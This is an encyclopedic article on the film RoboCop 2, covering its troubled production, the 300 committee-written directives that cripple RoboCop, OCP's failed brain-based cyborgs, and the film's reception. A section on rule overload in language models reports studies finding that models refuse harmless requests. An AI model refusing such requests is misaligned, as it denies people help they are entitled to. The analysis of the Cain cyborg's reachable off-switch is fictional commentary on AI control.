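# RoboCop 2 (1990): committee-written directives and a failed brain-based cyborg

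## The film and how it was made

*RoboCop 2* is an American science-fiction film and the sequel to Paul Verhoeven's *RoboCop* (1987). Orion Pictures released it on 22 June 1990. Irvin Kershner, who had made *The Empire Strikes Back*, directed it from a script by the comic-book writer Frank Miller and the screenwriter Walon Green. Peter Weller again plays RoboCop, a murdered police officer whom a corporation has rebuilt as a cyborg. The corporation tries to improve on him, first by rewriting the rules in his software and then by building a replacement around another man's brain. These attempts go badly, and the film treats both as satire.

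### RoboCop and his four directives

The 1987 film takes place in a near-future Detroit where a conglomerate, Omni Consumer Products (OCP), runs the police under contract and plans to replace the old city with its own development, Delta City. A drug gang tortures and kills Officer Alex Murphy. An OCP team builds an armoured body around his remains and tries to wipe his memory. OCP regards the resulting cyborg, RoboCop, as a product, but he slowly remembers that he was once Murphy.

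RoboCop's directives are rules in his software that he cannot choose to break. Fandom's *Prime Directives*, a fan-written reference page, lists the four he starts with: serve the public trust, protect the innocent, uphold the law, and a fourth that his display shows only as classified. The three open rules are broad, and RoboCop has to work out for himself what they require in a shop robbery or a hostage siege, but they still bind him. Filmsite's *RoboCop (1987)* recounts how he beats a confession out of the gang's leader, Clarence Boddicker, and wants to kill him, but has to arrest him instead because the third directive forbids the killing.

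Boddicker confesses that he works for Dick Jones, OCP's senior president, who turns out to be behind the fourth directive. RoboCop learns what the directive is only when he tries to arrest Jones and can't. Jones explains, "Any attempt to arrest a senior officer of OCP results in shutdown." As Fandom points out, that overstates it, since RoboCop keeps functioning and merely cannot make the arrest. At the climax, RoboCop plays the OCP board a recording in which Jones admits to murder, but the directive still stops him from acting against Jones, even when Jones puts a gun to the head of the company's chairman, known as the Old Man. The Old Man then fires Jones, so the directive no longer protects him, and RoboCop shoots him dead. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *RoboCop* stresses that the ending is less happy than it looks, because the Old Man still owns the police force, including RoboCop.

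Engineers call the written statement of what a machine should and should not do its specification. RoboCop's has four lines, and the one Jones wrote works as written for as long as he keeps his job. Value loading, a term from AI safety, is the wider problem of getting a machine to have the goals and values its makers intend. In the sequel, OCP tries two approaches, writing those values down as rules and starting from a mind that it thinks already has suitable ones.

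### The story of the sequel

Detroit cannot repay its debt to OCP, and the Old Man plans to foreclose on the city and build Delta City in its place. OCP underfunds the police so that crime will rise, and the officers go on strike. Much of the crime comes from Nuke, a highly addictive new drug sold by Cain, a gang leader who acts like a prophet, and his young lieutenant, Hob. RoboCop has stayed on duty with his partner, Anne Lewis. He goes after Cain, but the gang takes him apart and dumps the pieces outside his police station. Dr. Juliette Faxx, an OCP psychologist, has him repaired but gives him more than 300 new directives, which leave him useless until he gets rid of them. He then leads the police against Cain, who is badly hurt and taken into custody. Faxx uses Cain's brain in the machine meant to succeed RoboCop, expecting his craving for Nuke to keep him obedient. The Cain cyborg, which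 the film calls RoboCop 2, goes out of control at its public unveiling. RoboCop destroys it, and the Old Man prepares to blame Faxx.

### "The Corporate Wars"

Most of the production history comes from two accounts that do not match. Dan Persons wrote *Making the Blockbuster Sequel* for the July 1990 issue of the magazine Cinefantastique, as the film was coming out, and he talked to the writers who had lost the job. Jody Duncan's *Making of* draws on interviews by Paul Sammon, the production's publicist, and largely gives the view of the producer, Jon Davison.

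Edward Neumeier and Michael Miner, who had written the 1987 film, told Persons that Orion wanted a first draft of the sequel by 31 December 1987 and that they would lose a point of their stake in the film if they were late. They said Orion also hinted that it would throw them off the project if they did not work fast and do as it asked. They started in mid-September. At about the same time, they agreed to write *Company Man*, a black comedy about the CIA and the Contras, for the director Oliver Stone, and flew to Central America for two weeks of research. They submitted the RoboCop script on 1 January 1988, with a cover sheet on which they apologised for "lapses of grid-logic in this very rough draft".

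In the opening pages of the script, which they called *The Corporate Wars*, bank robbers with a cannon on a truck blow RoboCop to dust. A title card then moves the story forward 25 years. He wakes in a country of sealed cities, or "plexes", where robots serve the privileged and everyone else lives in shantytowns outside the walls. A former comedian is president, and an entrepreneur, Ted Flicker, is trying to buy the federal government. Two of Flicker's underlings plug RoboCop into the city's central computer. Other characters include a rapper from space, a gang of terrorists with a neutron bomb, and a security chief determined to clear out the shantytowns.

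Persons enjoyed the script's inventiveness but thought the plot nearly incomprehensible, with RoboCop a pawn in other people's schemes. Weller read it, found it too much like a cartoon and turned it down. Neumeier later said, in Voice Media Group's *Is Dallas Getting a Robocop Sequel?*, that the script "wasn't very good" and that the first film had exhausted the two of them. After the 2016 election, according to Film Stories, the president of MGM called Neumeier to ask whether he had really predicted a television star in the White House. MGM then developed the draft as *RoboCop Returns*, which never went into production, according to JoBlo's *RoboCop 2 (1990)*.

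### How the first writers lost the job

In Duncan's version, Davison turned the sequel down at first because he had no ideas for it and was busy with *Dick Tracy*. He joined after Orion responded coolly to the first draft, and spent four months with Neumeier and Miner on a completely new story. The work was going well when the pair suddenly left to write another film. The Writers Guild was on strike by then, so Orion could not hire anyone to replace them.

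The writers gave Persons a different account. They remembered a couple of months of meetings at which an executive might walk in and propose that RoboCop go to Washington and clean up a current scandal. After the strike began in March 1988, Orion's senior officers called every day to ask what they were writing. The two refused to write anything because the union would have fined them more than the studio was paying, so they put the script away and waited. Meanwhile, Davison signed his own company's agreement with the Guild and hired Frank Miller, ostensibly to write *RoboCop 3*. Persons reports that somebody then appears to have changed the 3 to a 2. Davison was not available to comment.

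The dates favour the writers' account. Their draft reached Orion on 1 January, so four months of work with Davison would have run to about May, two months into a strike that they say they were observing. The other film in Duncan's account is presumably *Company Man*, but they had taken that on the previous autumn, and it better explains why the first draft was so rough than why they vanished in the spring. The project did hurt them in the end. Stone dropped it, and by then, Persons writes, their standing at Orion was close to worthless. /Film's *The High-Concept RoboCop Sequel We'll Never Get To See* cites both the strike and the Stone script, while Neumeier, in Dread Central's *How the 1988 Writers Strike Killed THE CORPORATE WARS*, mentions only the strike. In remarks on RoboCop Archive's *RoboCop 2* page, Verhoeven recalls that he, the writers and the producer all wanted more time, but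 the studio was too impatient to give it and dropped the writers, so he walked away. Persons instead attributes Verhoeven's absence to his commitment to direct *Total Recall*.

Sources disagree about who thought of Miller. Duncan credits Davison, who admired the politics and black humour of Miller's Batman comic *The Dark Knight Returns*. Kleinman, in *The Dark, Messy Saga of Frank Miller's RoboCop*, credits Neumeier, who suggested both Miller and Alan Moore, the writer of *Watchmen*, to the studio. Moore was not interested in Hollywood.

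### Miller's script and Orion's date

Miller's treatment of September 1988 was bleaker than the finished film. In Persons's summary, OCP is clearing the slums for Delta City, and a small resistance army stands in the way. The company plans to lure the police into a massacre and blame the resistance. It also builds a new RoboCop with "no trace of free will", using the brain of a dim-witted addict named Kong. Meanwhile, a psychologist, Dr. Love, tries to break Murphy's will in a first version of the reprogramming scenes. RoboCop joins the rebels, and the story ends with him driving towards a war between rich and poor.

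Later drafts dropped most of the politics, including the resistance, and moved the emphasis from corporate tyranny to drugs. Kong became Cain, and Dr. Love became Dr. Faxx. At the end, RoboCop now faces one rampaging machine instead of the massed forces of OCP. Persons suspected a loss of nerve. Neumeier had the opposite complaint, that Miller's early material "wasn't a lot of fun". He said he was repeatedly asked in to read drafts and then thrown out under threat of a lawsuit. Walon Green, a co-writer of *The Wild Bunch*, helped shape the script, and Kleinman describes Green's rewrites as heavy. Miller later counted about half a dozen drafts, with "many hands as time went by".

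The search for a director was just as difficult. Alex Cox, who made *Repo Man*, said yes, then saw an *Exorcist* sequel and called back to say that there shouldn't be any sequels. Tim Hunter, the director of *River's Edge*, contributed the foreclosure of Detroit to the story before leaving in June 1989. Davison told Persons that Hunter had a lot of trouble with the script and decided the project wasn't for him. He told Duncan that the release date scared Hunter off, because shooting had to begin and nobody had yet worked out the story. The two reasons fit together, since the script had problems and there was no time to fix them.

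The date of Hunter's departure is less certain. Davison remembered that Hunter quit a month before they were due to go on location, but filming did not begin until 2 October, so the start had probably been delayed. According to JoBlo, Hunter left eleven weeks before filming, but Persons reported that this was when Kershner arrived. Davison gave Kershner the script on a Friday and told him that work started on Monday.

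Kershner took the job partly for the conflict between Murphy's human and mechanical sides. He saw RoboCop as a metaphor for people who are "becoming roboticized without knowing it". He thought a film of this size needed nine months of preparation, but he had less than three. He therefore kept Miller on set, and the two rewrote the following week's scenes while he shot the current ones. Weller also cut lines, arguing that RoboCop deals in facts and makes no value judgements. Kershner recalled that he first saw many of the locations on the morning of the shoot and had to improvise changes. To save time, he also refused to shoot sequences he expected to cut. Filming finished in mid-January 1990, only two days late.

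Orion set this pace, first hoping for a release at Christmas 1989 and then settling on the summer of 1990. "The studio came up with a release date before they even had a story," Davison told Duncan's interviewer, and he thought the film was bound to go wrong after that. He was explaining a film that had disappointed him, so his account calls for some caution, but Hunter's departure and the rewriting on the set both support it. The writers mocked the studio in the script by including a rule about avoiding meetings at Orion among those Faxx gives RoboCop.

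The studio was unsure whether it needed Weller (one argument was that anyone could wear the suit, as with the Mummy), and he came back only once there was a new script. In The A.V. Club's *Peter Weller on feminism, sequels, and more*, he says he told Davison, Kershner and Miller from the start that the film had no third act, and the answer was "the monster's going to be enough". He wanted RoboCop to face a person at the end, and suggested the Old Man, played by Dan O'Herlihy. The first film had included such a confrontation, with Jones in the boardroom, involving the fourth directive. Weller repeated the point years later to Kleek in *Peter Weller*, saying "I said this going in."

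When Persons interviewed him during the shoot, Weller talked about his character's arc and the improved suit. The article includes no complaint about the third act, but an actor promoting a film would be unlikely to volunteer one. If Weller did object, he had very little time to win the argument, because Kershner had storyboarded the big action scenes first and spent the first month of shooting on the climax, while he and Miller were still rewriting the scenes that lead up to it.

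## The committee's directives and why they disable RoboCop

### Where the rules come from

OCP has reasons to change RoboCop even before Cain's gang leaves him in pieces outside his station. His memories of being Murphy keep coming back, and the company treats them as a fault in its product, as Glenn Erickson explains in his 2017 review for Trailers From Hell. Faxx, who takes charge of the repair, is also developing his replacement, so she stands to gain if RoboCop performs badly.

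Accounts differ in what they say about Faxx's intent. Fandom's RoboCop Wiki reports that her new directives made RoboCop ineffective, without saying whether she meant them to. Erickson calls her devious. The review site Moria gives the fullest version, in which she sets up a citizens' committee, asks what people want from RoboCop, and deliberately uses the answers to load him with absurd and conflicting orders. This version explains both the public complaints and the sabotage, because the citizens supply the wishes and Faxx turns them into binding rules, knowing what they will do to him. Nobody on the committee has to want RoboCop to fail. Faxx acts in OCP's name, but the company's board doesn't write the rules.

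She programs him about 48 minutes into the film. The directives scroll up RoboCop's display, which the designers based on MS-DOS, the text-only operating system of office computers at the time. Most of them pass too quickly to read. RoboCop Archive notes that a string of hexadecimal codes in the same scene spells "Pete Kuran is a great guy". Peter Kuran supervised the film's photographic effects.

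### Twenty-seven directives out of 300

RoboCop Archive lists 27 of the new directives, numbered from 233 to 278 with some gaps. That is less than a tenth of the total, and the film-makers may never have written the rest.

Several of the directives would interfere with police work if RoboCop followed them. "Seek non-violent solutions" (278) is good advice unless somebody is shooting. "Avoid interpersonal conflicts" (241) would rule out much of a patrol officer's job, and "Suppress aggressiveness" (235) includes no instruction for dealing with a suspect who fights back.

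Others are so vague that a machine could not tell whether it had obeyed them. "Encourage awareness" (254) leaves out what people should be aware of, and "Be accessible" (239) could mean almost anything. The original directives were broad too, but an officer who has to uphold the law can at least look it up, and there is no equivalent book for "Promote pro-social values" (236).

Some of the directives concern etiquette. RoboCop must "Smile" (266), and he must not rush traffic lights (246) or splash pedestrians by driving through puddles (247). Directive 250 is "Don't walk across a ballroom floor swinging your arms". Rules like these do little harm by themselves, but each is called a "directive", like the order to protect the innocent.

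Kuran, not the screenwriters, added directive 262, "Avoid Orion meetings," as a joke about the studio. Den of Geek's *The Hidden Gag Aimed at its Makers* quotes him telling Premiere magazine in August 1991, "I just sort of put it in." The line is on screen for less than a second, but he thought somebody watching at home might spot it. Orion had no comment.

### On patrol

RoboCop goes back on the streets with Lewis, and he doesn't freeze. In the best-known moment of the sequence, he shoots around the head of a man who is smoking, then says, "Thank you for not smoking." Many cinemas ran the scene that summer as a public service announcement before other films. Erickson, who worked on the film's advertising, remembers his colleagues editing it.

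None of the 27 directives mentions smoking, so if a rule lies behind the scene, viewers never see it. The shooting breaks at least three directives that they do see: "Suppress aggressiveness", "Seek non-violent solutions" and "Avoid destructive behavior" (238). RoboCop still uses his gun to solve the problem, even though he now shows the courtesy and concern for public health that a committee might ask for.

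His conversation also suffers. In an exchange quoted on the website Movie Mistakes, he asks Lewis if the moon isn't wonderful tonight. She tells him it's still daytime. He replies, "It's the thought that counts," and she says they are going back to the station.

The line is a decent joke about "Promote positive attitude" (234), and it also shows how the rules have impaired him. Weller had insisted that RoboCop deals in facts, and people can't rely much on a police officer's word if he puts a pleasant remark ahead of what he can see. During the shoot, Weller described the reprogrammed RoboCop as "almost comical" and "kind of sadly impotent".

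### Are the directives contradictory?

No two of the 27 new orders contradict each other in the strict sense, although people often call them contradictory. Moria and Erickson both make the weaker claim that the orders conflict. Two rules strictly contradict each other when no action in any situation could satisfy both, as with "always speak" and "never speak." RoboCop can obey even "Talk things out" (261) and "If you haven't got anything nice to say don't talk" (245) at the same time when he has something nice to say.

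The trouble starts when RoboCop can't obey both the original directives and the new ones. Suppose a man runs out of a shop carrying a gun and stolen money. The third original directive, "uphold the law", requires RoboCop to arrest him, but five of the new directives also apply.

- "Avoid premature value judgements" (242) tells RoboCop not to assume that the man is a robber. Perhaps he owns the shop.
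- "Pool opinions before expressing yourself" (243) tells him to consult Lewis and any bystanders before he says what he thinks.
- "Talk things out" then requires a conversation with the gunman.
- Directive 245 forbids the obvious opening, because "Drop it, you're under arrest" is not a nice thing to say.
- By now the man has reached his car, and "Don't rush traffic lights" keeps RoboCop at the first red light.

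Only two of the new rules really conflict here, the one about talking things out and the one about keeping quiet unless the words are nice. RoboCop could follow both by complimenting the gunman. The rules do most of their damage by slowing him down. All five would suit a receptionist, but each adds a step or removes a quick option, and an arrest has to happen within seconds.

Longer lists also create more chances for rules to conflict. A set of *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. RoboCop's original four rules make 6 pairs, which anyone could check in an afternoon. Three hundred rules make 44,850. Most of these pairs will never conflict, since it is hard to imagine an emergency in which the ballroom rule is incompatible with the one about Orion. But if only one pair in a hundred did, there would still be about 450 conflicts. Adding rule 301 would create 300 new pairs, so each addition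 takes more checking than the one before. Conflicts that arise only among three rules together would take longer still to find, because 300 rules make almost 4.5 million groups of three.

The original directives already contained one such conflict, between upholding the law and sparing OCP's senior officers. The software resolved it with the corrupt but clear rule that the fourth directive always took priority.

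The readable new rules include no order of priority. If protecting the innocent ranked above everything Faxx added, RoboCop could run the red light and be rude to the gunman. He still would not know how to encourage awareness, but he could leave that until after the arrest.

### The electric shock

At the station, technicians plug a cable into RoboCop's head and display the directives on a screen. According to Fandom, they cannot find a way to remove the new directives without killing him. A massive electric shock is his only chance of clearing them, so he grabs a high-voltage transformer. The current knocks him out, and his system restarts without the new directives.

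Oddly, the directive "Avoid destructive behavior" does not stop RoboCop from electrocuting himself, and it didn't stop him from shooting at the smoker. In the first film, the fourth directive physically prevented him from arresting Jones. The new directives evidently influence his behavior without restricting it as tightly as the old ones did, and the film never explains the difference.

The shock probably also erases the original four directives, which matters more because it determines what guides RoboCop for the rest of the film. Fandom says that it deletes all of them and leaves him to his own judgement for the first time since Murphy's death, and the synopsis on Movie Pooper also calls him free of all directives. Erickson writes at one point only that the shock removes Faxx's programming, but he goes on to say that it frees RoboCop to be Murphy again. Fandom also notes that somebody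 has reinstalled the directives by the time of *RoboCop 3*, which would hardly be necessary if they had survived. The video game *RoboCop: Rogue City* suggests otherwise, because the fourth directive still stops him from arresting an OCP man, but the game came out in 2023 and is poor evidence of what the film-makers meant in 1990.

If so, RoboCop goes after Cain because he wants to. His software no longer requires him to serve the public trust, but he does it anyway and persuades other officers to join him. His behaviour fits the three open directives so closely that a viewer who missed the technicians' scene might not notice they had been erased. The hidden fourth directive would have made a better test, since without it RoboCop could try to arrest the Old Man. But when Lewis complains at the end that OCP will escape the blame again, he advises patience, telling her, "We're only human."

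Erickson finds this disappointing. He expected the shock to restore Murphy's personality, but afterwards he saw only "a less interesting generic crime fighter". The script does leave the point largely unspoken, but a later television series, *RoboCop: Prime Directives*, makes it explicit. RoboCop loses his directives again, and he tells his son that he will keep serving the public trust, protecting the innocent and upholding the law by his own choice.

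### Miller's first version

The reprogramming in Miller's treatment was crueller. In Kleinman's summary, the strain between OCP's software and what remains of Murphy's personality drives RoboCop half mad. His reckless crusade against crime then puts him in the care of Dr. Love, who likes to be called Mom. She puts him through a surprise birthday party and a reunion with his estranged wife, while thousands of platitudes, including one that disagreement is counterproductive, fill his field of vision.

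In Miller's version, Dr. Love tortures RoboCop with thousands of platitudes, and their content hardly matters as long as they keep coming. The finished film cuts them to a few hundred and gives them an innocent source, the citizens' committee. Faxx is no kinder than Dr. Love, but she can now present the damage as something the public asked for. The change makes the sequence funnier and extends Miller's satire of a company psychologist to the people she consults.

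Kershner welcomed the chance to make a "satiric comment on life in our time", and he described RoboCop as "a man in a no-exit situation", stuck inside an iron suit. He thought people were turning into robots themselves, so the new directives exaggerate something that was already happening to the audience, who also had to smile at work and commend sincere efforts.

### What the sequence satirises

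Barnes & Noble's synopsis calls the commands socially conscious and treats them as a sly joke about "political correctness", then a fairly new term for avoiding words and behaviour that might offend or exclude people. The list offers some support for this, since a liberal police reformer in 1990 might well have asked for "Avoid stereotyping" (273) and "Keep an open mind" (267), along with less violence. On this reading, the film sides with the tough cop against people who want him to be nicer.

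Erickson also finds the rules full of political correctness, but his description of the result as an "ineffective public relations moron" points towards the company. Much of the list does sound like staff training. "Participate in group activities" (240), "Encourage participation" (268) and "Commend sincere efforts" (258) have much more to do with management than with social justice. The ballroom rule fits neither category and sounds like old-fashioned etiquette.

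Reading the directives as corporate satire explains more of the film. Liberal citizens may have wanted a gentler RoboCop, but Faxx, who has a rival product to promote, decides to give him 300 rules and no way to choose between them. A company that is underfunding its own police has good reason to like caring language, which costs it nothing. Still, the film plays both the wishes and Faxx's use of them for laughs, so there is some basis for seeing a joke at the expense of well-meaning people.

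### Rule overload in language models

AI companies now give their language models, the systems behind chatbots, many rules in ordinary English. In 2025, Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested the effect of long lists of rules with a benchmark called IFScale. They gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules at once, each requiring the model to include a particular keyword. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that the strongest models in this test held steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined more sharply. It adds that other work has confirmed the general decline. Newer models may well cope with longer lists.

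*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) adds instructions to a fixed task and uses a program to check whether each one is followed. Compounding errors may explain why full obedience is so hard. A model that follows any single rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all 4 of 4 rules about 96% of the time, but all 300 of 300 only about 5% of the time.

A model that fails a test like IFScale still writes its text but leaves out some of the required words. This failure is harder to notice than RoboCop's, because a reader could easily overlook a few missing words out of 500, while Lewis can tell something is wrong with her partner after one remark about the moon.

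The film is more accurate about conflicts between rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. It found that the companies' written specifications contained contradictions and left too much open to interpretation. Where the models disagreed most, they broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often. *Mind the Gap* (2026), reviewing this work, reports that models set different priorities when principles are unclear or conflict. The tests also showed a pattern of refusing harmless requests, which is probably the closest these systems come to RoboCop's uselessness on patrol.

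## The failed prototypes and the Cain cyborg

OCP's other approach needs hardly any rules, because nobody has to write down values that the brain inside the machine already has. Murphy seems to show that this can work. The company plans to repeat his conversion with the brains of legally dead police officers, then mass-produce the result to replace human police. This programme is already going badly when Faxx starts work on RoboCop's directives.

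### The prototypes

RoboCop Archive's *Failed Prototypes* lists two new cyborgs on screen, though Erickson remembers three. They all kill themselves soon after OCP switches them on. One tries to do police work first. According to TV Tropes, it mumbles "Stop or I'll shoot" less and less clearly, kills several people, and shoots itself in the head. Its sirens then come on. The Old Man covers his face and complains that OCP has wasted $90 million.

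Craig Davies, who designed the prototypes, tried to think of the most terrible thing that could happen to a human being, and came up with a severed head stuffed into a diving bell and a person sealed in metal with only slits for eyes and mouth. The models were about a foot high. The one with the diving bell had a tiny screen inside, so that footage of Davies's own face could appear when the visor opened, just before the gunshot. For the other, the crew took a plastic skull found in the model shop, gave it painted beads for eyes and sawed off the top to fit a miniature brain. They wanted both machines to look cheap, as part of the joke.

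RoboCop Archive adds that the scene was meant to show that OCP's scientists didn't necessarily know what they had done right the first time. Faxx offers them an explanation.

### Faxx's theory of Murphy

Faxx blames the brains, not the machinery, for the failures. She thinks Murphy's strict Catholic upbringing and firm moral code kept him from suicide and strengthened his devotion to duty.

This is plausible, but her only evidence is one survivor, and Murphy had other advantages besides his religion. His memories came back slowly, his partner recognised him, and he had his own murderers to catch. Any of these might have kept him going, and OCP doesn't try to find out which did.

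Even if Faxx is right, her theory suggests using another devout police officer. Instead, she secretly searches among death-row inmates for someone who wants power and immortality. (According to Erickson, the criminals' photographs on her computer are of the film's crew, including Davison and the animator Phil Tippett.) She presumably reasons that a man who wants to live forever won't shoot himself when he wakes up in a steel body. But by her own account, Murphy's upbringing gave him a sense of duty as well as a reason to stay alive, and a desire for immortality replaces only the second. The prototype that kept repeating a police warning had the opposite problem, because he retained his training but lost his will to live.

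### Cain's record

Cain's character was well known. The RoboCop Wiki lists six counts of murder and 47 of disturbing the peace on his police record. He fought in the Amazon War, was court-martialled, and spent three years in prison before he escaped and developed Nuke. During the film he shoots a worker from his drug laboratory and pushes her out of his limousine. He also has a corrupt policeman cut open alive while Hob and Angie, Cain's lover, watch.

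RoboCop stops Cain only because Cain, driving an armoured truck, can't resist playing chicken against RoboCop's motorcycle. RoboCop crashes through the truck's windscreen, putting Cain in hospital. Faxx visits him there, tells a colleague that Cain has already died, and turns off his life support. Surgeons remove his brain with the eyes still attached, so he can see his own dissected face. Erickson notes that the head surgeon spends the operation complaining that his latest affair has become hospital gossip.

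In *Puppet Regime*, an essay on the film's digital effects, Greg Cwik sees Cain as "the willing collaboration of men" with technology's potential for evil. Cain does seem to enjoy his new power later, but he never agreed to the operation.

According to Movie Morgue Wiki, Faxx controls Cain by making him do OCP's dirty work to get his fix of Nuke. She doesn't expect him to share the company's aims.

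### The meeting with the mayor

Hob, who has taken over Cain's gang, offers to pay off Detroit's debt if Mayor Kuzak leaves the Nuke trade alone. The deal would ruin OCP's plan to foreclose on the city, so the company sends the Cain cyborg to stop it. Kuzak escapes through a sewer. Everyone else at the meeting dies, although Hob lives long enough to tell RoboCop that the cyborg has Cain's brain. The cyborg shows Cain's face to Angie on a screen, leers at her, and then crushes her head with a claw. Cwik compares this killing to the tantrum of an addict who needs a dose.

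The massacre went well for OCP, which, according to Movie Pooper, wanted everyone at the meeting dead and nearly succeeded. But it was a poor test of Cain's obedience, because he already had six counts of murder on his record. He may have killed because Faxx was holding the Nuke or because he wanted to, and the result would have been the same. Turning on his own gang doesn't prove that Faxx controlled him either, since he had never been sentimental about people who worked for him. Faxx would have learned more about her control over him by ordering him to spare someone.

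### The unveiling

That night OCP presents Delta City and its new police officer to the press. The Old Man predicts "a big call for this unit", which the company will build in Detroit, creating jobs. Then he holds up a canister of Nuke, apparently unaware of the effect this will have, and the cyborg tries to take it.

The cyborg's gun should still be harmless, because a remote control has to arm it, but the cyborg grabs the remote and arms the gun itself. Erickson points out that you can see the little light come on in a good copy of the film. He sees in that one gesture the whole irony of *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which a defence computer takes control of the missiles it was built to manage. In the storyboards, the cyborg also snaps the remote in half.

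RoboCop arrives and says, "Cain, let's take this outside." They fight their way from the top of the building to the street, while the Old Man shouts at them to behave themselves. Erickson estimates that the rampage lasts fifteen minutes and kills perhaps a hundred bystanders. Many police officers also die, and their guns have little effect. RoboCop goes back for the canister and gives it to Lewis, who offers it to the cyborg. When it stops to take the drug, RoboCop jumps on it from behind, breaks into the brain cavity, pulls out Cain's brain and smashes it on the ground.

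The Old Man worries about liability. "It's only money," he says, as quoted on Movie Mistakes. "What about criminal proceedings?" He, the executive Johnson and the lawyer Holzgang agree to say that Faxx acted without the company's support. This is partly true, since she hid her search among the prisoners and lied to get Cain's brain. But OCP sent the machine to the mayor's meeting, and the Old Man had just been promoting it in front of reporters.

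### Why Cain was the wrong brain

Faxx's choice succeeds by the one standard she set, because Cain does not kill himself. But she can't take his will to live without the rest of his personality. Murphy's reasons for staying alive, if she is right about them, involved duties to other people. Cain compares himself to Jesus, and his wish to live comes with a belief that he is entitled to whatever he wants. Faxx had even searched for a desire for power, although the cyborg would have to take orders.

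Faxx tries to make up for this with Nuke, but a reward can't replace shared values for long. Cain has a reason to obey only while obeying is the easiest way to get the drug. Once the canister is in front of him and he has a machine gun, taking it is easier. The arrangement depends on Faxx staying stronger than Cain, but she has put him in a body that the whole police force can't stop.

She was right about the craving, though. It interrupts Cain in the middle of a battle, when nothing else has worked, and gives RoboCop the few seconds he needs to kill him. But OCP wanted a police officer, who would also have to behave well between doses.

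The remote control is the closest thing the Cain cyborg has to an off switch, and it fails because the cyborg can reach it. OCP could have kept it in another room. The same remote that disarms the gun can also arm it, no matter who is holding it.

The film never explains why OCP left out something like the fourth directive, or how the company would mass-produce a machine that depends on one man's brain and his addiction. Every new unit would presumably need another dying addict and a steady supply of an illegal drug.

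Cain is a limited example of value loading in AI because he is a human brain with a known history. OCP could have read his police file before arming him, whereas a trained program has no such history to check.

### Kong

In Miller's treatment, OCP uses the brain of Kong, an addict who is nearly Cain's opposite, with hardly any will of his own. Inverse describes OCP as wanting a model without any "pesky morals or humanity". Faxx, who in this version is named Julian and heads OCP, keeps Kong's brain calm by removing all text from his field of vision and filling it with happy faces.

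Kong is still dangerous, and several police officers die before RoboCop defeats him. But the happy faces have some advantages over Nuke as a means of control, because they can't run out and nobody can hold them up in front of him from a stage.

The change also shifts some of the blame away from OCP. Kong would have killed for OCP in a massacre the company had planned. Cain kills for OCP once, at the mayor's meeting, but by the unveiling he has turned on his owners, so the company seems more reckless than murderous.

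### Building the monster

Davies started designing the Cain cyborg before the script was finished or anyone had settled what the cyborg should be. He said he combined elements of modern society, "in particular, the modern American male", into one giant figure. It has an enormous chest, a tiny waist and four arms on revolving turrets, some of them ending in guns. It has two steel shutters where the head should be. RoboCop's mouth and chin are nearly always visible, so the audience can see there is a man inside, but with the shutters closed Cain might be any piece of military equipment.

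Tippett animated the machine with stop-motion, in which animators photograph a puppet, moving it slightly between frames. He had also animated ED-209, the bumbling robot of the first film, and wanted this machine to be less comic. ED-209 was easy to take in at a glance, but he wanted viewers to have trouble working out what the new machine was, at least in the early shots.

The complexity also had a pettier motive. In The A.V. Club's *A special effects legend reminisces about creating RoboCop 2's Cain*, Tippett explains that Davies (by then known as Craig Hayes) was upset by the ED-209 model kits released after the first film, so he designed something that "no one in their right mind would try to reproduce". The workshop had to build eight identical puppets, each about 14 inches tall, because Tippett had as many as eight crews working on 160 animated shots, roughly four times as many as in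 the first film.

### The face on the screen

Cain's face appears as a computer image on a screen that slides out from behind the armour. The catalogue entry in the ACM SIGGRAPH History Archives, which cover computer graphics, says the puppet recalls "his human existence" through this face. The face is the clearest sign that OCP has installed a person and not just a component.

A small company called deGraf/Wahrman made the face in two weeks, starting from a laser scan of Tom Noonan, who plays Cain. The puppeteer Trey Stokes performed it live, as he recalls in *The crazy story of how Cain got his CG puppeteered head*, a 2020 interview with befores & afters. On similar characters, he turned the head and worked the jaw with his right hand, and used a joystick with his left to change the shape of the mouth or move the eyes. The model had to be very simple for the computer to animate it live,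 so the face was a mask with no head behind it. If he moved it too fast, the picture skipped.

On other jobs Stokes had to hide these faults. Cain was a malfunctioning prototype, so Stokes could turn the face far enough to show the empty space behind it and push its expressions further than any human face would go. He also improvised, because ten seconds of performance took only ten seconds to record. The film-makers asked for about 90 seconds of animation and got four minutes.

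Getting the face into the puppet took much longer. A film camera under a black cloth photographed each frame from a monitor. Tippett's team had the film copied to laserdisc, which could hold a single frame still, and fed the picture to a tiny Sony television inside the puppet. For every frame, the animators moved the puppet slightly, advanced the face by one frame and took a photograph.

There was no time to build proper models for Cain's death. A programmer, Greg Ercolano, opened the file that described the face, a long list of numbers, and told Stokes to change some of them. Stokes changed a few at random. When he loaded the results, Cain's forehead tore open, or the whole face burst into what Stokes calls "a demented starfish".

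## How the film was received, 1990 to 2026

### Box office and scores

*RoboCop 2* opened second at the American box office, behind *Dick Tracy*, which Davison had given up to make *RoboCop 2*. It grossed about $45.7 million in the United States on a budget of $25 to 30 million. The first film had grossed about $53 million and cost much less. Cinemas usually keep around half of ticket sales, so Orion probably didn't recover even $25 million from American cinemas, though foreign and video sales were still to come. Erickson heard at the time that the film took $17 million in its first weekend, but he couldn't confirm the figure later. He remembers ticket sales dropping quickly after that.

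Orion badly needed a hit, and Den of Geek even says the studio was counting on *RoboCop 2* to save it. Orion went bankrupt in 1991 but stayed in business and released *RoboCop 3* itself in 1993, contrary to Den of Geek's claim that the studio was gone before it could release the third film.

Opening-night audiences polled by CinemaScore gave the film a B− on a scale from A to F, a weak grade from people keen enough to go on the first night. On Rotten Tomatoes, as of 19 September 2026, 31% of 143 critics' reviews and 37% of more than 50,000 audience ratings were favourable. The first film had 84% on both measures. Metacritic, which averages critics' marks, gave the sequel 42 out of 100 in 2021, based on 22 reviews. That average suggests that many of the critics who didn't recommend the film still found something to like. Roger Ebert of the Chicago Sun-Times was one of them, and thought it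 "strange how funny it is, for a movie so bad".

### The child killer

Hob, Cain's lieutenant, looks about 12. Ebert called the film's use of him "beneath contempt". Deseret News' *RoboCop 2 Proves That Hollywood Is Out of Control*, published the day the film opened, objected to the film's treatment of children in general, including a scene in which a Little League baseball team robs a stereo shop and beats the owner with bats. Both reviews compared Hob's swearing to Eddie Murphy's. Janet Maslin of the New York Times complained that the film first exploits the shock of an innocent-looking killer and then gives him a tearful deathbed scene.

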